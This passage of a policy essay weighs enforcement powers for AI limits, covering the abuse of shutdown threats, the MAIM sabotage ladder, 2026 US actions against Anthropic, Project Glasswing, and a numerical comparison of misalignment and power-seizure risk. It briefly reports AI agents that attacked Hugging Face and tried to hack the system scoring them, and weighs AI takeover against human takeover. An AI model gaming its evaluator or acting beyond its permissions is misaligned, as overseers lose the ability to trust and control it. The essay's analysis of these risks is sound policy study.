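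Part of an AI company's loss would be easier to measure, because chip records show how many hours of work it missed. An enforcement body could pay for those hours automatically, at a published rate, and leave the company to claim separately for lost customers. The money should come from a separate fund, because officials might avoid admitting mistakes if payments reduced their inspection budget. Publishing the number of payments would also let outsiders see how often the system made false accusations.

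A few violators would receive compensation because nobody could prove what they had done, but that is a reasonable price for making innocent companies more willing to accept a pause. Compensation would do much less to restrain an operator who knew a company was innocent and wanted to stop its work anyway.

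## Whether the power to disable AI projects would be used for other ends

An operator with the power to disable AI projects might stop an innocent company's work to get a trade concession from the company's government, or better terms on a military contract. The power could be useful for such purposes because so much else depends on AI.

### Five ways to stop a project

An operator can refuse to sell a project chips, withdraw permission for its work, shut its chips down remotely, sabotage its computers or physically attack the site. The table roughly compares these methods.

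| Means | Speed | Can the operator undo it? | Would the target know who did it? | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Months or years | Yes, but the target has lost time | Usually | Small at first, then spread across the economy |
| Withdrawing permission | Hours or days | Yes | Yes | Customers lose the service |
| Remote shutdown built into chips | Minutes, or when a license expires | Yes, unless the chip destroys itself | Yes, if the order is signed | Everyone using the data center loses it |
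| Cyber sabotage | Fast, but only after long preparation | Sometimes | Often not | Can spread to other systems |
| Physical attack | Hours or days | No | Usually | Can kill people and cut off power |

Reversible measures are fairer to the accused, but threats to use them are also the most believable. Few people would believe a government that threatened to bomb a data center over fishing rights, because the attack could start a war. A threat to let a country's chip licenses lapse for a weekend would be more believable, because the operator would risk little and could blame the lapse on a technical review.

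Secret sabotage is a poor way to extract a concession, because the target has to know who is making the threat and what they want. It is better suited to holding back a competitor, because training runs fail often enough for ordinary reasons that the victim might not suspect anyone.

### Why a shutdown threat reaches so far

Closing a country's data centers could stop its banks, hospitals and parts of its army, so an inspector with the power to close them would have far more influence over the country than one who could only close a chemical weapons plant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. They are worried about people losing control to AI, but the same dependence would also give power to anyone who could switch the AI off.

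Suppose a shutdown would cost a country D, and its leaders think there is a probability p that the operator will carry out its threat. If they care only about the money, they should accept any demand that costs less than

p × D

If a two-week shutdown would cost the country $5 billion a day, the total cost, D, is $70 billion. It would then be worth paying up to $7 billion to remove a 10 percent chance of a shutdown. If the country came to rely on AI twice as much, the same threat would be worth twice as much to the operator.

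Abuse through threats of a shutdown is hard to detect. If the target gives in, there is no shutdown order in the log and no false accusation for a court to overturn, so an auditor might conclude that the agency had never misused its power. Joint control of the shutdown keys would still help, because one key-holder couldn't carry out a threat if the others refused to sign. Companies and governments would also need a safe way to report threats that nobody carried out.

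### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three argue that the most powerful states can already disable each other's AI projects, without any treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack.

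The argument is that states would have a strong reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to using it to dominate the world. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would put everyone in danger, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be relatively easy, since missiles can reach any data center above ground, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to try for dominance.

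"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers or their power plants. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. To keep a conflict from escalating by accident, the paper recommends that states tell each other what they would respond to and build large data centers far from cities. It also recommends that they learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

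Critics doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on evidence about an unfinished project. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. States may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, because chips and buildings don't reliably show how close a project is to success.

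Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that securing them against a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They add that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone. This answer is fair for large projects but weaker for a small team that has found a much more efficient method.

Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who both work on AI policy, also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project, since a developer with copies of its code could start again elsewhere. The MAIM paper partly accepts this, presenting the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification rather than as an arrangement that would last for decades.

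A state might also decide that attacking a nuclear power's data centers is too dangerous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that experts disagree widely about how likely such preventive attacks are, and place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think them most likely. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in a 2025 reply to critics that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a state could do to earn its rivals' trust.

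A state that could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections could also use it to demand territory or a better trade deal, and MAIM has no rule against this. Superpowers would have some protection because each could threaten the other in return, but a country that could not sabotage anyone would have none.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 show how officials have used some of these powers. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February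 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

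Anthropic challenged the decision in court and lost. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was considering its options.

The department tried to change Anthropic's rules by threatening to exclude it, but Anthropic kept both prohibitions. The department could still turn to other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

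This did not disable an AI project, because Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to other customers. Any buyer may reject a seller's terms. The demand also concerned how the military would use Claude, so it was not for an unrelated concession.

The dispute is still a warning about enforcement systems, because companies would probably supply the AI. A supplier's contract might forbid using its AI inspectors against journalists or political opponents. A government that disliked the clause could threaten to label the supplier a security risk and, if the supplier refused to drop it, buy from a competitor without such a clause. A legislature could make the restriction much stronger by requiring it of every supplier.

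### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

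*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's reasons for the order, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help people carry out cyberattacks. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Another official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

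Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, says the government provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the company said, the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

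The Commerce Department relied on its power to send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license to export something. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chipmaking technology to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, although its order covered foreigners from every country. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

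It is legally unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user sees the model's answers but not its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, while Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

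Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Legion Legaltech, another company, sued the government on June 23, but the dispute ended through negotiation. In late June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reports. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

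In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed among other things to look for security risks and address them. Noqta, a technology site, reports that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. As Anthropic prepared to go public, Fortune (2026) pointed out that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models again.

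The order shows how quickly a government can withdraw an AI model worldwide with just a letter. The reported concessions matched the security problem officials had described, so the order doesn't prove that they had another motive. Amazon also had a financial interest in keeping Fable on sale, which makes it less likely that the concern was invented. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the earlier dispute influenced the decision.

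Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model widely only after the government approved in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes Anthropic's experience served as an implicit threat to other developers. If so, the threat may have worked without anyone carrying it out, though OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway.

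In August, the government finished a "voluntary framework" for releasing models but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name, even though a June 2 executive order had said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The think tank says that in such a system, a president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company's model to help a competitor. It does not claim that either has happened.

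It also accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and calls on Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Amodei had proposed a similar power, with protection against political favoritism, only days before the order. Anthropic and its critics in government therefore agree that someone should be able to block an unsafe model, but Anthropic wants the process to follow published rules.

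Officials can also pressure developers through government purchasing. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can use its contracts to require what the executive order left voluntary. A law that covered only export controls would not prevent this.

Customers can also respond to a threat by switching to another model. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run on their own computers. Neither customers who switched to it nor people who wanted to misuse it would have to worry about an American order. If an enforcer uses its power too freely, people may move to systems it cannot control, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

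### China's suspicion of Nvidia chips

China had reacted similarly to a shutdown power that may not have existed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. The agency said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely.

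Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that the chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in switch. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American plan from the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted phone calls, which failed partly because researchers found flaws in it.

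Chinese officials went on to discourage companies from buying the H20. The dispute shows how hard it would be to persuade a rival to accept chips with a real shutdown switch. In March 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed such chips, which would stop working in unauthorized countries or without regular approval. The dispute doesn't show that the United States could have shut down Chinese data centers, or that it had tried to. China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers, so the security complaint may have been partly an excuse.

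Reber's argument applies to enforcement too, since anyone who stole the means to operate a switch would gain the enforcer's power without any of the safeguards on it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose such switches, which would make its chips harder to sell.

The sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China offers better evidence that governments bargain with such powers. The United States had stopped the sales in April 2025 on security grounds. In July it agreed to allow them again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses, though neither the magnets nor the payments reduced any security risk the chips posed.

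China also had leverage, because American factories needed the magnets. The United States was trading a restriction for something it needed rather than dictating terms. But the deal shows that a restriction introduced for security can quickly become something to trade, without anyone abusing a secret power.

### Promises a rival could believe

An operator could promise to use its power only to enforce AI limits. Patell and Guest consider a closely related problem, how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give two reasons such promises are hard to believe. A country may have little need to keep its promise once it is far stronger, as with Aschenbrenner's offer to rivals. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds when they see what they could gain.

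An operator could not prove its good intentions by spending money, such as by building an expensive center for foreign inspectors. An operator that planned to abuse its power would be just as willing to pay, because it would have more to gain from being trusted.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty works if it is at least as large as the country's gain from breaking the promise. Rivals then don't need to know whether the government is peaceful or aggressive, since either kind would keep the promise. But if the gain is world domination, hardly any penalty is large enough.

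A penalty may work better against an enforcer who threatens AI projects to win a trade concession than against one who seeks domination, because a concession is worth much less. Such threats are hard to detect, though, and a lower chance of detection requires a larger penalty. If a concession is worth $20 billion and the enforcer is certain to be caught, a penalty slightly above $20 billion is enough. If only one threat in ten is detected, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion.

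Breaking a public promise does a little damage to a government's reputation. But voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if their own country benefits. Patell and Guest think new laws would be somewhat more convincing. An American president normally has to tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert actions, but can limit this to eight senior members and may be able to keep everyone else uninformed indefinitely. If Congress removed that option, more people could object to secret sabotage of a foreign AI project.

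The June order shows how easily a government can get around a written limit. The executive order's statement about licensing covered only the powers in one section, so the Commerce Department could use a different power ten days later. For the same reason, a promise not to misuse shutdowns would have to cover export controls, government contracts and cyberattacks.

Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative ways for a country to restrain itself:

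- **Putting assets in escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a third country, an idea Scher and colleagues also mention, and use them remotely. It would lose them if it broke its promise, unless it took them back by force.
- **Automatic penalties.** If a country attacked first, some of its own AI systems or weapons would lock. An enforcer could face the same penalty for disabling a site without an approved finding, but a rival might fake the evidence that triggered it.
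- **Weapons with built-in limits.** A missile might be unable to fire unless an attack had occurred, or unable to enter certain countries. A limit on location is easier to check than a judgment about who attacked first.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. If one party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this penalty in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese objections. But the penalty applied to Iran, and an agreement to enforce limits on AI would need one that worked against the United States or China.

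Built-in limits seem the most promising for an enforcement system because rivals could examine the equipment without trusting the operator's intentions. A switch might stop frontier training but not existing services, as the baseline rules proposed for flexHEGs would. If this limit reduced a country's losses from $5 billion to $200 million a day, the value of the two-week threat in the earlier example would fall from $7 billion to $280 million.

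Patell and Guest point out that a country may not be sure that its rival could dominate it, or would want to, so even imperfect reassurance from such a switch could be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance would also only have to last until the weaker country caught up. But they warn that limiting some weapons reassures nobody if the rest of the arsenal has no limits. A state that accepted a limited switch would still have cyberweapons that its rivals could not count.

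## Whether restraint adds more concentration of power than it prevents

No safeguard would make an enforcement system perfectly safe. Anyone deciding whether to build one therefore has to estimate how much it would change the risk of misalignment and the risk of a seizure of power, and how bad each outcome would be.

### The comparison in numbers

Restraint is worth its dangers if

(fall in misalignment risk) × (harm of a misalignment catastrophe) > (rise in seizure risk) × (harm of a seizure)

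Here a seizure means that a small group takes power and entrenches itself. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative:

| Case | Misalignment catastrophe | Entrenched seizure | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 20% | 5% | – |
| Restraint with moderate dangers | 12% | 8% | Unless a seizure is more than about 2.7 times as bad |
| Restraint with severe dangers | 12% | 15% | Only if a seizure is less than 0.8 times as bad |
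| Restraint that also prevents seizures | 12% | 3% | Always |

In the moderate case, restraint lowers misalignment risk by 8 points and raises seizure risk by 3, so it is worthwhile unless a seizure of power is more than about 2.7 times as bad as misalignment. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would accept restraint. In the severe case, seizure risk rises by 10 points, and the same person would reject it. On Carlsmith's ranking, a domestic regulator would be closer to the moderate case and a single dominant project closer to the severe one.

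Part of the rise would occur even if enforcement created no new danger. Suppose seizures of power happen only in futures that avoid a misalignment catastrophe. Without restraint, those are 80 percent of futures, so a 5 percent risk of seizure overall means a 6.25 percent risk within them. If restraint raised that share to 88 percent and left the risk within those futures unchanged, the overall risk would still rise to 5.5 percent, because a seizure would be possible in more futures.

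Delay also prolongs risks that safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1 percent a year, and the average person's risk of dying at 0.75 percent a year. He concludes that each year of delay has to cut misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for a few years of delay, but perhaps not for decades. His calculation assumes ideal restraint, with no added concentration of power.

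The benefits of each additional year of restraint would probably shrink over time. Suppose six years of restraint cut misalignment risk by 3, 2, 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, for a total of 8. Suppose each year also added 0.5 points to the risk of a seizure of power and 0.1 points to other existential risk. If a seizure were as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, only the first four years would be worthwhile. If it were twice as bad, only the first three would be. Six years would still be better than none in both cases, so a government that compared only the totals could keep its limits for too long.

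### Concentration without restraint

The table's 5 percent starting risk of seizure is an assumption, and a race without limits might make the risk much higher. A few companies already own most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

This figure overstates the concentration of AI development, because the leading developers don't use all of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But Epoch thinks their share could become much larger within a few years. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts only three American companies at the frontier, though China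 has dozens of strong developers.

Outsiders have so far kept up fairly well. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. While the gap stays this small, no company can keep a general lead over everyone else for long. But if AI research sped up fivefold, a four-month lag would leave outsiders as far behind as a 20-month lag does today.

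### Project Glasswing

Companies can also keep their strongest models to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. *Project Glasswing* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, and Anthropic wanted such flaws fixed before attackers had similar tools. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June.

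Forethought's report on coups treats exclusive access of this kind as a risk factor. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* presents Glasswing as a useful precedent because it strengthened defenders first, but objects that a private company decided which infrastructure deserved protection without any agreed criteria. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the think tank Stimson Center, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first such model, but warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI.

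Governments may have their own reasons to keep access narrow. Leicht suggests in *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency might want to learn which software flaws a new model was about to reveal, so it could exploit them before anyone fixed them.

The restriction has been narrower than it first looked. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, about two months after Glasswing began. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the newest restricted and public versions are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, the restricted version scored 75.3 percent and the public version scored 74.6 percent. Vetted organizations mainly gain the hacking and biology abilities that the public version's safeguards block.

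Glasswing limited who could use Mythos but did not limit development. Anthropic's staff could use the model and were free to build a stronger one while most outsiders waited. A limit on development would have constrained the staff too. If companies are going to withhold dangerous models anyway, limiting development could leave power less concentrated than letting them continue development in private. This is a good reason to think restraint might reduce the risk that someone seizes power, provided the enforcers don't exempt themselves.

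### Concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that a small group could also gain control gradually. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills. With advanced AI, the billionaire could buy more compute instead, so wealth would turn into power much faster.

Hadshar shares Drago and Laine's worry that governments would neglect people whose work they no longer needed. If events also moved too fast to follow without AI, people might rely on AI systems whose advice subtly favored the companies that built them. People might not notice what was happening, or might be unable to organize against it.

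In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but political parties choose candidates with the help of AI that favors big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer better handouts to voters who no longer have jobs but are fairly content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in. Because elections continue, there may never be an obvious moment to resist.

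Hadshar's article also has a fictional scenario in which racing leads to the kind of centralized project that critics of restraint fear. An American company automates AI research in 2029, and competitors in China are only months behind. To win the race, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. The company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI that advises the other members. By 2035 its executives effectively control the council's decisions.

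The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it, and Hadshar accepts that power may stay distributed. AI self-improvement could stall, or competition could keep giving the public better models. Development limits would also address only part of the problem, because they could stop one company from getting far ahead but companies could still replace workers with the models already permitted.

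### What institutions could do with more time

Carlsmith argues that delay could help societies adopt AI without losing their checks and balances. Even governments that doubt the danger of misalignment might join an agreement to stop a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

Hadshar suggests ways governments could use the time gained through restraint, such as giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI, building data centers in more democracies and protecting whistleblowers. These measures could take years of legislation and construction, whereas a company that automated AI research might get far ahead in months. Restraint would therefore be most useful if it started before anyone had such a lead.

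But institutions might waste the time that restraint gives them. When Hadshar updated the article in 2025, only a few dozen people were working to prevent AI from concentrating power. Carlsmith warns that power can become more concentrated during a pause, while knowledge about AI safety is unlikely to get worse. It is also harder to say when a society is ready, so officials who wanted to extend their powers could always claim that it isn't. Some remedies only move the danger from one group to another. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by a company harder but could make one by the government easier.

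### Who might gain from a delay

An authoritarian state could use the delay to catch up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. More recent reports disagree about the trend. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) describes experts who think China is erasing the American lead. Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

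If American developers alone slowed to half speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. It might last somewhat longer, because developers who learn from American models would slow down too.

Fear of authoritarian rule is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a fairly weak one against an agreement that both sides keep. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose the first country values extinction at 0 and a world it leads at 1, and that going slowly together leads to a world halfway in value between one it leads and one its rival leads. If the rival is going slowly, the first country should do the same as long as it values a world led by the rival at more than about 0.11.

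Delay could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers. Gul notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025. A licensing system that favored established companies might have kept it out. A cap on model capability would be more equalizing, since followers could keep improving until they reached it. If downloadable models stayed as far behind as they are now, they would reach the cap within months unless governments restricted them as well. But the leaders would still have more chips, and a company with ten times as many could run ten times as many copies of the same model.

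An emergency authority that became permanent could be worse than either. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarian leaders could capture institutions that governments had built to control other global dangers, though it does not consider this particularly likely. If someone had even a 0.5 percent chance each year of capturing the enforcement system and entrenching themselves, the cumulative chance would be about 3 percent after 6 years and 10 percent after 21, matching the rises in the moderate and severe cases. The system could therefore be worth having for 6 years but not for 21, unless the longer halt also reduced misalignment risk much further.

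### Whether tyranny is as bad as extinction

People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about restraint because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a misalignment catastrophe means extinction. Restraint with moderate dangers would then be a mistake only if life under the tyranny were worth less than about −1.7, which means it would be so bad that it far outweighed everything good about a free future. Restraint with severe dangers would be a mistake if life under the tyranny were worth less than 0.2. Some people might put a world where everyone was comfortable but had no say in anything below that level.

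*Stable totalitarianism* calls a tyranny lasting centuries or millennia as bad as extinction, or worse, because people would be stuck in a terrible situation with little hope of recovery. Hadshar gives some reasons to be less pessimistic but doesn't find them especially convincing. AI might make everyone rich, and rulers who could never lose power would have less need to torture dissidents. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could still prefer tyranny to extinction, since most of those people would probably survive.

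Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers train AI to be kind and honest. He thinks people willing to take over the world would probably be worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over would also be worse than the average AI, because its training would have failed in at least one important way, but he thinks its values might still be fairly good.

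Davidson first made this argument in January 2025, and admits that it may rely too much on how AI behaved then. Future systems would learn more from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. This concern seems real, given that agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system scoring them. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay recalls that several researchers had already concluded that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover.

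If Davidson is right, restraint looks less attractive but could still be worthwhile. Suppose a future under misaligned AI would be worth 0.3 and a future under a human tyrant would be worth 0.1. A seizure of power would then be about 1.3 times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, still well below 2.7.

Much also depends on whether people could ever overthrow the tyranny. Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades. Hadshar points out in the interview with Qureshi that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but that a single world regime would have no rivals. AI could also carry out a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. Rival dictators might have AI enforce a permanent division of the world between them, though Hadshar is not sure this will be technically possible.

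Suppose a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and one lasting a few decades would be 5 percent as bad. If a seizure of power had a 30 percent chance of becoming permanent, it would be about a third as bad as extinction on average, and restraint would prevent more harm than it caused even in the severe case. In that case, restraint would cause more harm than it prevented only if the chance of permanence were above 79 percent. Measures that kept a tyranny reversible, such as leaving several countries able to build their own AI, could therefore be as useful as measures that made a seizure less likely.

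### What would change the estimates

The time it takes outsiders to catch up would be good evidence of how much racing concentrates power. If the lag between closed and downloadable models grew from four months to a year or more, the case for restraint would be stronger, as long as the limits also applied to the leading companies. Outsiders also need to know how long companies use their best models before anyone else gets them. Companies could report when each model finished training, who had access to it and when the public got a comparable version.

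Researchers could help estimate how much a year of delay reduces misalignment risk by repeating auditing games each year with that year's best models. If auditors did no better after another year of preparation, extra time might reduce the risk by much less than the table assumes. If they improved quickly, a short period of restraint might achieve most of what a long one could.

China's behavior under a limited agreement would also be informative. Both countries could start by capping a small class of training runs and letting each other check the results. If each could detect violations the other had planted as a test, they would have less reason to fear falling behind under a broader agreement.

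The best evidence about seizure risk would be how governments used their first enforcement powers. It would be reassuring if they let temporary powers expire on time and penalized companies they had favored. If they instead renewed the powers without explaining why, or used them to win unrelated concessions, an estimate of 0.5 percent a year would look much too low. At 2 percent a year, seizure risk would rise by 10 points in about five years, instead of 21 years at 0.5 percent.
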